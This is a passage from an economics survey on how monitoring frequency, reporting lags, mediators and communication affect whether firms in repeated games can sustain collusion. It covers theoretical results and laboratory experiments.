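Suppose the firms choose their period length before they start to compete, a flexible plant costs no more than an inflexible one, and each firm can see the other's choice. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that the firms then choose an intermediate length, where collusion is most profitable. In the example market, with the threat of a permanent return to static output, each firm's profit peaks at just over 0.123 when they set output about every six years. It is about 0.122 with periods of one year or ten.

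If the firms choose secretly, each picks the shortest period available, because it wants to be able to react to prices regardless of what the other firm chose. Collusion then fails, although both firms would earn more if neither could react.

The same happens if output is always flexible and the firms choose how often to look at prices, because each would secretly look all the time. A delay therefore helps only if the firms cannot undo it, or if each can check that the other has not undone it.

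### When output and data move at different speeds

Firms may be able to change output every day but receive market data only once a month, or the other way round. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that the lower of the two frequencies determines how much they can collude.

If firms fix output for a month but see prices daily, the daily prices reveal no more about output than their monthly average does, because they all reflect the same output. The firms also cannot act on an early warning until the month ends.

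If output can change daily but the firms see only the monthly average price, they get no new information to react to during the month. A firm that cheats then does best to spread its extra output evenly. Against a rival that produces 1/4, a firm that produces 3/8 for half the month and 1/4 for the other half earns 0.133 on average. If it produces 5/16 throughout, it lowers the average price by the same amount and earns 0.137. Its best way to cheat is therefore to hold output constant all month, which it could also do if it could set output only once a month.

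Firms that could change output daily but saw only monthly data could therefore earn up to 0.119, the upper bound for monthly decisions. With daily data, they would earn practically no more than the static profit of 0.111. The higher profit is possible only if firms don't learn the price sooner from their own receipts, which would be difficult to prevent in a market where they sell every day.

### A survey alongside the price

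Firms that see prices continuously can still collude if they have a second, slower source of information. Suppose an independent agency publishes a yearly industry survey whose errors are unrelated to random price movements. The firms can then ignore the price, and start a price war only when the survey indicates excessive output.

The firms still watch the price all year, but they can no longer use it to judge when cheating is safe. As long as both comply, a high price in spring means only that demand was strong, which doesn't help either firm predict the survey's error. Cheating is therefore as risky in December as it was in January. If the survey were as informative as a yearly average price, the firms could collude as well as if they set output once a year.

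For surveys to sustain collusion, the interval between them has to stay the same even when the firms can change output more often. Sannikov and Skrzypacz contrast the survey with the price of an input that both firms use, which the firms may be able to observe as often as they can change output. Each price reading then covers a shorter time and contains more noise, so collusion fails as it does when firms rely on the price of their own product.

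### Prices that arrive late

Suppose the firms can change output at any moment and see prices continuously, but with a delay of d. Sannikov and Skrzypacz divide time into segments of length d and let the firms alternate between collusion and static output.

With a delay of one year, the firms collude in the first year. During the second year they see the first year's prices, but they produce the static output regardless of those prices. At the end of the second year they compare the first year's average price with a cutoff, and either collude again in the third year or start a price war.

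During a collusive year, a firm sees no prices that reflect its output in that year, so it cannot adjust its behavior in response to the test. By the time it can see how the test is going, it can no longer influence the result. It also has no reason to depart from the static output in the second year.

The drawbacks of this arrangement are that the firms collude only half the time and that a cheat faces punishment a year later than it would if the firms set output once a year and saw the average price at once. The discount factor between one collusive segment and the next is e^(−2rd) instead of e^(−rd). In the example market, if the firms threaten a permanent return to static output, a one-year delay lets them keep about 39 percent of the gain from full collusion. A one-month delay lets them keep about 19 percent, and without any delay they would keep nothing.

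### One report for many periods

Pearce and colleagues had already shown in 1991 that late reports can help players who can change their actions in every period. In their model, players receive the signals from n periods together, at the end of the last one. As n grows, the payoff from cooperation rises and approaches that of full cooperation, as *Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019) summarizes.

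To see why, suppose that a month brings bad news with probability p if both players cooperate and Lp if one cheats. The players receive a report every n months and punish only if every month in it was bad. If both cooperate, the probability of such a report is pⁿ. If one cheats for a single month, it is Lpⁿ, so it rises by the same factor as the probability of one bad month. Deterring a month of cheating therefore costs the players (1 − δ)g/(L − 1) in expected punishment, where δ is the monthly discount factor and g the gain from cheating. With monthly reports they pay this cost every month. With a report every n months they pay it once per report, because one threat deters cheating in all the months that the report covers. Their average payoff is

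v = π − g/[(L − 1)(1 + δ + … + δⁿ⁻¹)],

where π is the payoff from cooperation without punishments. For patient players, the loss is about 1/n of what it would be with monthly reports. Cheating in several months is even less attractive, since two months of it make the punishment L² times as likely.

Suppose π and g are 1, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, and the probability of a bad month is 10 percent under cooperation and 30 percent under cheating. With monthly reports, the players end cooperation with a probability of about 8 percent after each bad month, so cooperation lasts ten years on average and v is 0.5. With a report every two months, they can overlook a single bad month and end cooperation with a probability of 56 percent if both months are bad. Cooperation then lasts thirty years on average, and v rises to 0.75.

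The players cannot continue in this way for long. Three bad months out of three are so rare that the punishment would have to cost about five times as much as cooperation is worth. Players with a discount rate of 1 percent could use this test, but at 10 percent they must also punish reports with fewer bad months, which are weaker evidence. The table shows what they can achieve with the best test for each interval. (Own calculation, for players who try to cooperate in every month and threaten to end cooperation for good.)

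| Time between reports | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.50 |
| Two months | 0.75 |
| One year | 0.85 |
| Three years | 0.87 |
| Five years | 0.87 |
| Ten years | Cooperation fails |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few months of delay. With a report every ten years, a player who cheats in the first month faces no punishment for almost a decade. Cheating in one month out of 120 also has little effect on the total number of bad months, so no credible threat can deter cheating that early.

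### Steady and irregular lags

A lag can help even when reports do not come in batches. Obara and Bhaskar study a firm that sells to a succession of customers, each of whom buys once. The firm is tempted to put in less effort, which makes a bad product more likely, and each product's quality becomes public only after a lag.

If the lag is always one period, one bad report only puts the firm on watch. Only a second bad report in a row can start a punishment, and even then a random draw may keep the firm on watch instead. Because the firm chooses its effort in the second period before it learns how the first product turned out, one threat can again cover two periods. For a patient firm, this roughly halves the loss from false alarms.

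In general, the loss g/(L − 1) is divided by 1 + E, where E is the expected discounted wait until the first report of any kind arrives. E is 0 without a lag and δ with a steady lag of one period. Now suppose that the quality of half of all products becomes known at once and that of the other half after two periods. The average lag is still one period, but the average wait for the first report is only 0.75 periods. The first report comes immediately with probability 1/2, after one period with probability 1/4 (when the first product's quality is delayed but the second's is known at once), and after two periods otherwise.

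If g is 1 and L is 3, a very patient firm earns 0.5 without a lag, 0.75 with the steady lag and 0.71 with the irregular one. Obara and Bhaskar prove that a more variable lag with the same average is generally worse for the firm. Their formula gives an upper limit at every discount factor, but a firm can reach it only if it is patient enough.

### When players receive the news at different times

In the schemes so far, everyone receives reports at the same time. But players may learn about the same event at different times, without knowing what the others have already seen. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) show how players can cooperate despite these lags.

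If every signal arrives within K periods, the players divide the game into K + 1 separate threads. With a maximum lag of two periods, one thread consists of periods 1, 4, 7 and so on, another of periods 2, 5, 8, and the last of periods 3, 6, 9. Players ignore signals from other threads, so in period 7 they respond only to the signals from periods 1 and 4, which everyone has received by then. Each thread works like the original game without lags.

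This requires more patience because the next round of the same thread is K + 1 periods away, so the effective discount factor falls from δ to δ^(K+1). The two firms that could see each other's output needed a discount factor of at least 0.53 to collude at the monopoly output by threatening static play. If that information could arrive up to three periods late, they would need at least 0.85.

Threads preserve cooperation that would be possible without lags, but they do not make prices more informative. If firms changed output daily and received each price 30 days late, they would need 31 threads, and each decision in a thread would depend on a single day's price, which is far too noisy. The firms need to combine threads with the long segments that Sannikov and Skrzypacz use. With a delay of one year, they could treat odd and even years as separate threads and collude in each using prices from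 its own earlier years. They would never have to spend a year at the static output, and they would keep about 74 percent of the collusive gain instead of 39 percent.

If signals can take arbitrarily long or never arrive, no gap between rounds is certain to be long enough for players to receive them. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that patient players can still cooperate in two settings. In the first, there are only two players, and any signals that arrive are almost perfectly accurate. In the second, all players would eventually see the same noisy signal, and they can send each other messages. Players in this second setting wait, then announce what, if anything, they have seen. If nobody has seen the signal, or if the announcements conflict, they return to the static equilibrium for good. Missing signals have to be rare because they can end cooperation this way even when nobody has cheated.

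These results assume that the distribution of lags, counted in periods, stays the same as players become more patient. Fudenberg and colleagues do not know how quickly the lags could lengthen without destroying cooperation. This matters when firms act more often, because a one-month lag is one period for firms that decide monthly but about 30 for firms that decide daily.

When news is Brownian, even a slight difference in when players see it can make punishment harder to coordinate. Fudenberg and Olszewski explain this with players who punish when a signal crosses a cutoff. A player who sees a value very close to the cutoff believes the other is about equally likely to see a value on either side. The players then can't be sure of switching to punishment together, which can lower the best payoff from such schemes. A published survey avoids the problem because everyone reads the same figure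 on the same day.

### How much delay can achieve

Delaying reports cannot compensate for evidence that is too weak relative to the players' impatience. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in any equilibrium, a player's average gain from a given way of cheating must satisfy

gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) · detectability · variance of the player's payoff].

This holds under any schedule of reports and however the signals are distributed, even if only a neutral mediator sees them.

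In one example, two partners each earn 1 if both cooperate. A partner who cheats alone earns 2 and leaves the other with −1, and both earn 0 if both cheat. Suppose a separate public signal of each partner's action is correct 60 percent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit on their average payoff is 0.87. If the signals arrive three periods late and the partners use four threads, the discount factor within each thread is 0.66, and the limit falls to 0.5. Here the delay only postpones punishment, because each thread still relies on the signals of one period at a time.

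Pooling signals from many periods improves the evidence, but also makes each signal less likely to affect whether players punish. Suppose players review 100 periods together, each of which is equally likely to produce a good or a bad signal when they cooperate. If they punish whenever the number of good signals is below average, the signal from any one period determines whether they punish about 8 percent of the time. With a cutoff two standard deviations below the average, this falls to about 1 percent, and with a cutoff three standard deviations below, to about 0.1 percent. A cutoff far below the average therefore deters cheating only if the punishment is very large.

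Large punishments are a particular disadvantage for players who could otherwise use transfers. *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) compares players who see every signal with players who see none and follow a mediator's recommendations. The paper assumes identifiability, so players who see every signal can transfer small amounts of future payoff between them after each one. Pooling the signals gives better evidence, but it requires larger rewards and penalties, which are harder to provide without lowering the players' total payoff. This nearly cancels the benefit of pooling.

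With finitely many actions, players who see every signal lose an amount proportional to √(1 − δ) compared with full efficiency. Withholding all the signals can reduce this loss by at most a factor of order √(−log(1 − δ)). If δ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the loss falls to a tenth of its earlier size, while that factor grows only from 2.1 to 3.0. If the set of possible payoffs has a smoothly curved edge, withholding signals reduces the loss by no more than a constant factor, however patient the players are. Sugaya and Wolitzky attribute the much larger gains from delay in the work of Pearce and colleagues and of Sannikov and Skrzypacz to the lack of signals that distinguish between the players, which rules out transfers of future payoff.

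## Can private instructions or greater patience overturn the result?

Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved their result for firms that follow public strategies, which depend only on past prices. A firm also knows its own past output, and a strategy that uses this knowledge is private. The knowledge adds nothing if the firm never randomizes, because its plan and past prices already determine what it produced. Private strategies can therefore help only firms that sometimes choose their output at random and remember what they chose.

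### Testing a rival in secret

Michihiro Kandori and Ichiro Obara showed in 2006 how players can use such a record. In the two-firm case, a firm would occasionally test its rival by secretly producing an unusual quantity, and would give special weight to the prices it sees during these tests. This reduces false alarms if the rival's cheating affects the price more during a test than at other times. In the example market it never does, because demand is linear, so an extra unit always lowers the expected price by the same amount.

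Tests can help when the demand function is curved. Suppose the price reacts ten times as strongly during a test as at other times. The test then helps at most as much as cutting the noise to a tenth, which would let firms act about 100 times as often before collusion failed. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that as long as the slope of the demand function is bounded, such tests still produce false alarms with a probability of about order √Δ, where Δ is the period length. Collusion based on these tests therefore disappears as Δ approaches zero.

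They conjectured, but did not prove, that firms earn only the static profit in every equilibrium, even with private strategies. The proof is difficult because the problem no longer reduces to a single period. Each firm's best choice depends on what it believes about its rival's private record, and that belief can depend on everything the firm has seen and done.

### Confidential instructions

In *The Power of Communication*, Rahman (2014) gives the firms a mediator who sends each one confidential instructions. The price still follows a Brownian motion, production is still flexible, and the firms cannot pay each other. Rahman finds that they can nevertheless collude, through either "secret monitoring" or "infrequent coordination". The instructions are not binding, and the firms follow them only because it is in their own interest.

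This shows that the impossibility of collusion depends on more than the noise in the price and the speed of production, but it does not refute the conjecture, which concerns firms that cannot communicate.

### How secret monitoring works

*The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree* (Rahman 2014) explains secret monitoring with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 2 and the other earns −1, so a player always earns 1 more by defecting.

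Both players see a signal that moves up or down by √Δ in each period. It moves up with probability ½(1 + x√Δ), where x is x₂ if both cooperate, x₁ if one does and x₀ if neither does. As Δ shrinks, the signal approaches a Brownian motion that moves by x per unit of time on average. Suppose that x₂ > x₁ > x₀, so that each player's cooperation makes a rise more likely.

In every period the mediator privately tells each player either to cooperate, with probability 1 − μ, or to defect, with probability μ, drawing the two instructions independently. After the signal moves, the mediator announces both instructions, and the players transfer future payoff between them depending on what the instructions were. The table shows the scheme for μ = 0.1.

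| Instructions | Probability | After a rise | After a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 81% | No transfer | No transfer |
| One cooperates, one defects | 18% | Defector gives w to cooperator | Cooperator gives w to defector |
| Both defect | 1% | No transfer | No transfer |

If the mediator tells a player to cooperate, the player earns 1 − 2μ on average in the current period by obeying and 2(1 − μ) by defecting, which is 1 more. The current period has a weight of 1 − δ in the player's average payoff.

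With probability μ, the mediator has told the other player to defect. The signal then moves with x₁ if the first player obeys and with x₀ otherwise, so disobedience lowers the expected transfer by w(x₁ − x₀)√Δ. The player obeys if

δμw(x₁ − x₀)√Δ ≥ 1 − δ.

Since 1 − δ is never more than rΔ, it is enough that

δμw ≥ r√Δ/(x₁ − x₀).

With μ = 0.1, a discount rate r of 5 percent a year, daily moves and x₁ − x₀ = 4, the transfer w is about 0.0065. This is 0.65 percent of the value of permanent cooperation, or about 48 days of it. Defecting for one day gains a player as much as one day of cooperation is worth. The transfer must be much larger than that because the player faces it only one time in ten, and defecting then changes the balance between rises and falls by only about a fifth.

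A player whom the mediator tells to defect would like the signal to fall, but defecting is already the most the player can do to make it fall. Cooperating instead would reduce this player's current-period payoff by 1 and make an unfavorable transfer more likely. As with the capacity limit, the player who receives the penalty can do nothing more to cause it.

Secrecy lets the players use this arrangement while cooperating most of the time. On most days nobody defects and no transfer follows, but neither player knows in advance which days these will be. Each earns 1 − μ on average, or 0.9 in the example, before any loss from the transfers. If the drifts x₀, x₁ and x₂ are 1, 5 and 8, as in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's partnership with many small customers, players with these payoffs who are limited to public strategies can earn a combined total of at most 1, by taking turns. With the mediator, patient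 players can earn a combined total of almost 2.

The scheme still works when the players act frequently because the transfers shrink fast enough as periods get shorter. The total payoff lost through a transfer is proportional to w². Since w is proportional to √Δ, this loss is proportional to Δ, as is the weight of a period, so the loss over time does not depend on how often the players act. It is roughly proportional to r/μ, so the players must be patient if monitoring is to be rare. With μ = 0.01 they could earn up to 0.99, but the transfer would have to be ten times as large.

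### Secret monitoring between two firms

Firms defect by producing more, so a firm that can always produce a little more is harder to deter. Suppose each firm in the example market has a capacity of 1/2. The mediator normally tells a firm to produce 1/4, but with 10 percent probability tells it to produce at capacity. If only one firm is told to produce at capacity, the expected price is 1/4. The other firm then pays that firm 2.25 times any shortfall from the expected price and receives from it 2.25 times any excess.

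A firm told to produce 1/4 would gain 0.225 per unit by producing slightly more but lose the same amount in expected transfers, so it obeys. The firm at capacity would profit from a lower price but cannot produce more. Each firm earns about 0.118 on average, compared with 0.111 without collusion. If the mediator gives the unusual instruction only 1 percent of the time, each earns 0.124, almost half the monopoly profit, and the firms never need a price war. Sannikov and Skrzypacz had suggested that random production at capacity might make such transfers possible.

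The scheme fails if both firms always have room to expand, because the price again does not reveal which of them overproduced. Rahman accepts this limit in the online appendix to *The Power of Communication*. In that case, punishing both firms costs on the order of r√Δ in each period, while the benefit of colluding is only of order rΔ.

### When the mediator cannot tell who disobeyed

The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma if the signal does not consistently rise or fall with the number of cooperators. Suppose the signal's level is the same with no cooperators as with two (x₀ = x₂) but lower with one (x₁), as in a project that suffers most when the partners' efforts do not match. Consider a player who always does the opposite of what the mediator says. If both players had the same instruction, exactly one now cooperates, and the signal is the same whichever of them disobeyed. If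 they had different instructions, either both cooperate or neither does, and the signal is again the same in both cases.

The mediator therefore cannot use transfers alone and has to destroy value. Rahman limits the loss with infrequent coordination. The mediator divides time into blocks, keeps all instructions secret until the end of each block, and punishes players only then. Firms that pool two months of public prices fail to collude because each can relax its restraint after a good first month. Rahman's players also see the signal throughout the block, but they do not know whether a movement has helped or hurt them.

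The mediator achieves this by giving each player a secret score. After a fall in the signal, or if the player had the instruction to defect, the score moves up or down with equal probability. After a rise, the score of a player with the instruction to cooperate depends on what the other player was supposed to do:

- If the other had the instruction to defect, the score falls for certain.
- If the other had the instruction to cooperate, the score falls with a probability of about 44 percent.

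These figures are for μ = 0.1 and very short periods. An obedient player believes that the other has the instruction to cooperate with a probability of 90 percent, and 0.9 × 44.4 + 0.1 × 100 is 50 percent. A rise therefore gives the player no information about the score. But if the player secretly defects, a rise is more likely to come when the other is defecting too, and so the score tends to fall. In the limit, its average decline after such a deviation is at most

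μ(x₀ + x₂ − 2x₁)

per unit of time. This is positive here, and if x₀ + x₂ is less than 2x₁, the mediator can reverse the roles of rises and falls.

A player loses future payoff if the score at the end of the block is below a cutoff. Rahman sets the cutoff at this maximum decline multiplied by the length of the block, so even a player who cheats the whole time expects to end no lower than the cutoff. Each further act of cheating is at least as risky as the first, which means cheating never becomes safe or stops mattering.

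Between them, secret monitoring and infrequent coordination let sufficiently patient players come close to full cooperation in every version of this prisoner's dilemma, however often they act, except when x₀, x₁ and x₂ are all equal. In that case, players can learn nothing about anyone's behavior from the signal.

### How much patience this takes

Rahman proves that a low enough discount rate exists but does not calculate typical values. The formulas for the prisoner's dilemma make it possible to do so. Suppose that x₀ and x₂ are 10, x₁ is 0 and μ is 0.1. This signal is very informative. Over a year, its average differs by ten standard deviations between one cooperator and two. The table assumes very short periods, and its last column shows the highest discount rate at which the necessary punishment does not exceed the whole value of cooperation. (Own calculation.)

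| Length of a block | Chance of punishment per block | Payoff of very patient players | Highest workable discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3% | 0.48 | 2.5% a year |
| 2¼ years | 0.13% | 0.70 | 0.2% a year |
| 4 years | 0.003% | 0.78 | 0.005% a year |

Longer blocks make false alarms rarer, but the punishment has to grow to compensate. At ordinary discount rates, players could not use even the shortest block in the table. Rahman chose the cutoff to keep the proof simple and leaves open which cutoff is best, so a better scheme might work for less patient players.

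In the appendix, Rahman builds a secret score for a market in which the price is total output raised to a negative power. The mediator usually recommends the collusive output and sometimes a little more or less. After a price rise, a firm's score tends to worsen if its rival received an unusual recommendation and to improve otherwise.

Rahman's construction does not work with linear demand, because an extra unit lowers the expected price by the same amount whatever the rival has been producing. No score can therefore both stay hidden from a firm and respond strongly enough to its cheating. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's numerical example has linear demand, so infrequent coordination does not overturn their result there, although secret monitoring still can if capacity is limited.

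Rahman also has to rule out very small deviations. The profit from a little extra output is roughly proportional to the extra amount, but the effect on the score is roughly proportional to the square of that amount. A firm that overproduces by one tenth as much therefore gains about a tenth of the profit with only about a hundredth of the risk. The scheme works only if deviations have some minimum size, which might be the case if firms can produce only in whole batches or pay a fixed cost each time they change output.

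### Who could play the mediator?

The mediator must draw instructions at random, keep them secret and later announce them truthfully. In the secret monitoring example, a player who learned that the other had been told to cooperate could defect without risk, and would have this opportunity nine days out of ten. Each player would therefore pay for this information, and the mediator would have to refuse to sell it.

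The mediator does not see the players' actions, so their incentives to obey depend entirely on the design of the scheme. The mediator must know how much the players gain by defecting and how strongly the signal responds. If x₁ − x₀ were 2 instead of 4, a transfer of 0.0065 would offset only half the gain from defecting, and both players would ignore instructions to cooperate.

Rahman notes that the mediator could be a machine, and that players can sometimes replace it by announcing their intended actions before they act. This works only if they are indifferent about what to announce, which is not always possible. Françoise Forges had earlier shown how ordinary conversation can replace a mediator, but her result required at least four players. Rahman regards a trade association as part of such a communication system rather than the mediator itself.

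Cooperation requires much weaker conditions when players privately observe different signals and report them to the mediator. Each player's score can then depend on the others' reports, which that player cannot see. With a public signal, the mediator must instead use secret instructions to disguise what everyone has observed.

Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, show that communication can help firms collude without a mediator. In their model, firms see neither the prices nor the sales of their rivals. Under some conditions, and at a fixed discount factor, unverifiable messages between the firms support almost perfect collusion, while every equilibrium without messages falls short of it by some minimum amount. The result does not require firms to become ever more patient, but it also does not cover ever shorter periods.

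### Why the order of the limits matters

Without a mediator, greater patience restores collusion only if the period length Δ stays fixed. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that the firms in their market approach full collusion as the discount rate r approaches zero for a given Δ. Collusion disappears if r is instead held fixed while Δ approaches zero.

The upper bound for the example market shows how much more the period length matters than patience. In the formula for that bound, false alarms cost each firm its temptation to cheat multiplied by

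B = (σ/√Δ) · Φ(z)/φ(z),

where z is again the position of the cutoff in standard deviations. Taking B as given, the best output is (1 + 3B)/4, and the firms keep a share of about (1 − 9B)² of the gain from full collusion. They keep nothing once B reaches 1/9.

When the discount rate falls to a tenth, the cutoff moves outward by only about half a standard deviation, which reduces B slightly. When the period falls to a hundredth, σ/√Δ becomes ten times as large. The table shows the largest share of the collusive gain that the firms could keep, with a threat of zero profit forever and σ = 0.03. (Own calculation.)

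| Firms can change output | r = 10% a year | r = 1% a year | r = 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 84% | 87% | 88% |
| Once a month | 55% | 61% | 64% |
| 100 times a year | 12% | 17% | 22% |
| Once a day | Almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Firms that decide monthly gain more by switching to yearly decisions than by becoming a hundred times as patient. With daily decisions, they could keep half of the collusive gain only if their discount rate were about 10⁻⁶⁵ a year. If they halved the period, they would need a discount rate of roughly the square of that number to keep the same share.

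A firm's discount rate depends largely on interest rates and the risk of losing the business, and neither is likely to bring it close to zero. But technology can shorten the time between decisions from months to minutes. For a market with flexible production and continuous prices, it is therefore more realistic to hold r fixed and make Δ small. The other limit better describes industries where firms commit to output for a season or a year, although the first row of the table shows that such firms don't need exceptional patience to collude.

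Even when the length of a period is fixed, patience restores full collusion only because normally distributed noise makes some very low prices almost conclusive evidence of cheating. In a partnership that Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin studied in 1986, each period ends in success or failure. As Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain, a failure is only moderate evidence of low effort however patient the partners are, so they fall well short of full cooperation.

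Private strategies can also depend too delicately on how patient the players are. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers strategies that remain an equilibrium at every discount factor close enough to 1, so players need not know exactly how patient they are. If each player sees a private signal, and the signals are independent given the actions, the only such equilibrium in games like the prisoner's dilemma is to play the static equilibrium in every round.

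### What no scheme can exceed

In 2023, Sugaya and Wolitzky set a limit on a player's average gain from cheating. The limit applies to public and private strategies, and with any mediator. It rises with the players' patience, the detectability of cheating and the variance of the player's payoff.

Deterring cheating requires a player's future payoff to vary with the signals. The less the signals reveal about cheating, the more it has to vary. This variation must appear in the player's actual earnings fairly soon, because discounting makes distant payoffs worth little. Adding up the necessary variation over all periods gives the limit.

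A scheme can create unusually strong incentives at one moment by making later payoffs depend heavily on what happens then, but this leaves less variation in payoffs to create incentives at other times. Sugaya and Wolitzky average over the whole game and obtain a limit on the gain that grows only with 1/√(1 − δ) as players become more patient. Earlier limits considered each moment separately and grew with 1/(1 − δ), so they were much less restrictive.

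In the example market, the temptation to produce slightly more averages 1/4 per unit when the firms together produce the monopoly output. The limit then requires each firm's profit to vary over time with a standard deviation of at least σ√r/4, regardless of the period length. With σ = 0.03 and a discount rate of 10 percent, this minimum is 0.0024, or about 2 percent of half the monopoly profit. If the firms could vary their shares between nothing and the whole monopoly profit, the limit would rule out the monopoly output only if σ exceeded about 1.6, more than fifty times its value in the example.

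The limit therefore does not explain why collusion fails in this market. It counts variation in both directions, but in the best symmetric scheme future profits can only fall, and both firms lose when they do. A symmetric scheme can satisfy the limit easily and still fail because of false alarms.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's converse, which guarantees cooperation when detectability is much larger than 1 − δ, also requires that no signal be extremely rare. In a prisoner's dilemma with a separate, nearly Brownian signal of each player's action, the players can come within 10 percent of full cooperation only if detectability is at least twice 1 − δ, but the converse guarantees this only when detectability is about 339 times 1 − δ.

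When r is fixed and Δ shrinks, the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ stays constant. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this the "edge case" between their two results and describe it as "detail-dependent". The details include whether signals identify the cheat and whether players can use secret instructions. If public signals identify the cheat, private strategies add little, because as players become more patient, their payoffs cannot approach full efficiency much faster than the rate √(1 − δ), which public strategies already achieve.

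Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, extend this approach to large groups with independent noise in the observation of each player. They measure monitoring by its channel capacity, the amount of information it can transmit. Cooperation is impossible if the capacity per player is much smaller than the discount rate. They find that cooperation requires far stricter conditions in a class of equilibria that generalizes symmetric schemes.

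## What do laboratory experiments and cartel records show?

The theory describes what collusion rational firms could sustain. Firms that could collude may still fail to, because producing the static equilibrium output is always an equilibrium too. Economists have looked for the predicted effects in laboratory games, in which students play for money, and in the records of cartels that authorities broke up.

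### When players can see each other's choices

Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea (2012) had pairs of subjects play a 60-second prisoner's dilemma. Each player could see what the other was doing, and the experimenters varied how often players could change their choice. When players could do so almost continuously, the median rate of cooperation was about 90 percent, as Bigoni and colleagues report. When they could choose only once, it was close to zero.

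In theory, players should never cooperate in a game with a known end, because they have no future cooperation to protect in the last moment, and therefore none in the moment before it. Friedman and Oprea assume instead that players are content to come close to their best possible payoff. Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, summarize the argument that players cooperate until some point near the end, and that quick reactions leave them little to gain from defecting sooner. So when actions are visible, Axelrod's advice to interact more often works very well.

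### A market with a noisy price

Bigoni and colleagues ran the first direct test of the opposite prediction at Tilburg University in 2009. Two subjects each produced 3 or 4 units per period. The price was 12 minus total output, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1.3. This price was the only evidence either subject had of the other's choice. Each could expect a profit of 2 if both produced 3, and 0 if both produced 4, which was the static equilibrium. A subject who produced 4 while the other produced 3 could expect a profit of 4, and the other could expect a loss of 1.

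Subjects could change output every one, two or three periods, depending on the treatment. After each block of periods, the game continued with a probability of 90, 82 or 74 percent, respectively. These probabilities took the place of discounting and kept the average game between 10 and 12 periods long. Everyone played seven games, each with a new partner.

According to Bigoni and colleagues, theory allows collusion in this market only at the intermediate speed, when subjects decide every two periods. But the three cases are very close. With α again the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of punishment when one firm cheats, the profits in this game make collusion possible only if β − 2α is at least (1 − δ)/δ. The table compares the highest value that any cutoff price can achieve with the value that collusion requires. (Own calculation.)

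| Periods between decisions | Highest β − 2α | Required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 0.323 | 0.351 |

The predicted pattern would have appeared only if subjects responded to very small differences. Those who decided every period could also have colluded if the game had continued with a probability of 91 percent instead of 90, and those who decided every two periods could not have colluded if the probability had been 81 percent instead of 82. Even in the favorable case, the best scheme of this kind earns each firm only about 1.4 of the possible 2 because of false alarms.

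The prediction also covers only schemes in which both firms always produce the same amount as each other. Bigoni and colleagues extend it to unequal schemes by citing the 2007 proof, but that proof requires that both firms be able to produce a little more, and in the experiment a firm that produces 4 cannot. The profits are the same as in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's partnership, in which the partners could take turns working. Subjects in the experiment could likewise take turns producing 3, with the next turn depending on the price. This is an equilibrium at all three speeds and earns each subject 1.5 on average (own calculation). Strangers who cannot talk would have trouble finding this equilibrium.

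In the 2012 working paper, which reports on 96 subjects, the cooperation rate was 24.7 percent when subjects decided every period, 25.4 percent when they decided every two periods and 20.5 percent when they decided every three. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only four independent groups of subjects at each speed, the experiment could have detected only large differences. Changes in behavior over the seven games showed signs of the predicted pattern. Subjects who decided every period cooperated the most at first, but their cooperation declined, as did that of subjects who decided every three periods. Subjects who decided every two periods maintained their cooperation and cooperated the most by the last games, though their lead over those who decided every period was not significant.

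The version published in 2019 has 144 subjects in the same three treatments and no longer shows the hint of a pattern. Cooperation fell to very low levels at every speed. Subjects behaved somewhat like the firms in the theory, since they tended to stop cooperating after a low price and did not resume after a high one. They may simply have failed to agree on an available equilibrium, so Bigoni and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 144 subjects who could talk first.

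### Two minutes of chat

Cooperation roughly tripled when the two partners could exchange text messages for two minutes before each game. They could write what they liked but could not communicate again once the game began.

| Periods between decisions | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Length of initial cooperation with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7% | 70.1% | 2.9 periods |
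| 2 | 24.1% | 73.9% | 5.9 periods |
| 3 | 22.9% | 66.0% | 3.1 periods |

The overall cooperation rates with chat do not differ significantly. The last column shows how long pairs cooperated before the first defection, and those who decided every two periods cooperated significantly longer than the other two groups. This was partly because their games happened to last longer. When Bigoni and colleagues adjust for game length, the lead in initial cooperation over subjects who decided every period is no longer significant, but the overall cooperation rate becomes 11 to 13 percentage points higher with decisions every two periods than at the other speeds. So there is evidence that cooperation peaks at an intermediate speed, but it depends on the measure and on the adjustment for game length.

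Two research assistants classified the 504 conversations without knowing which treatment each came from. Subjects who decided every period talked most about false alarms, asking for or promising leniency after a low price in 18.5 percent of their conversations, compared with 9.5 percent among those who decided every two periods and 4.8 percent among those who decided every three. One wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me". Subjects who decided every period also made threats about twice as often as the others. Among pairs who decided every one or two periods, those who had discussed leniency cooperated for longer. Threats made no significant difference at any decision frequency.

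A promise of leniency should fail, because a partner who believes the promise can cheat more safely. Many subjects still kept cooperating at speeds where no scheme that treats both firms alike is an equilibrium. Taking turns does not explain their cooperation either, because it would produce a cooperation rate of 50 percent and they reached about 70. The most likely explanation is that people feel bound by what they have told each other. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that speed matters, but much less than communication.

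### Late news in a fast game

Evdokimov and Rahman tested a different part of the theory, the claim that late reports help. Their 248 students at the University of Minnesota played a prisoner's dilemma with periods of 0.15 seconds. Each player earned 15 points per period if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 20 and the other earned 0. Neither saw the other's choice, but both saw a signal that moved up or down. It had a 75 percent chance of moving up if both cooperated and a 50 percent chance otherwise.

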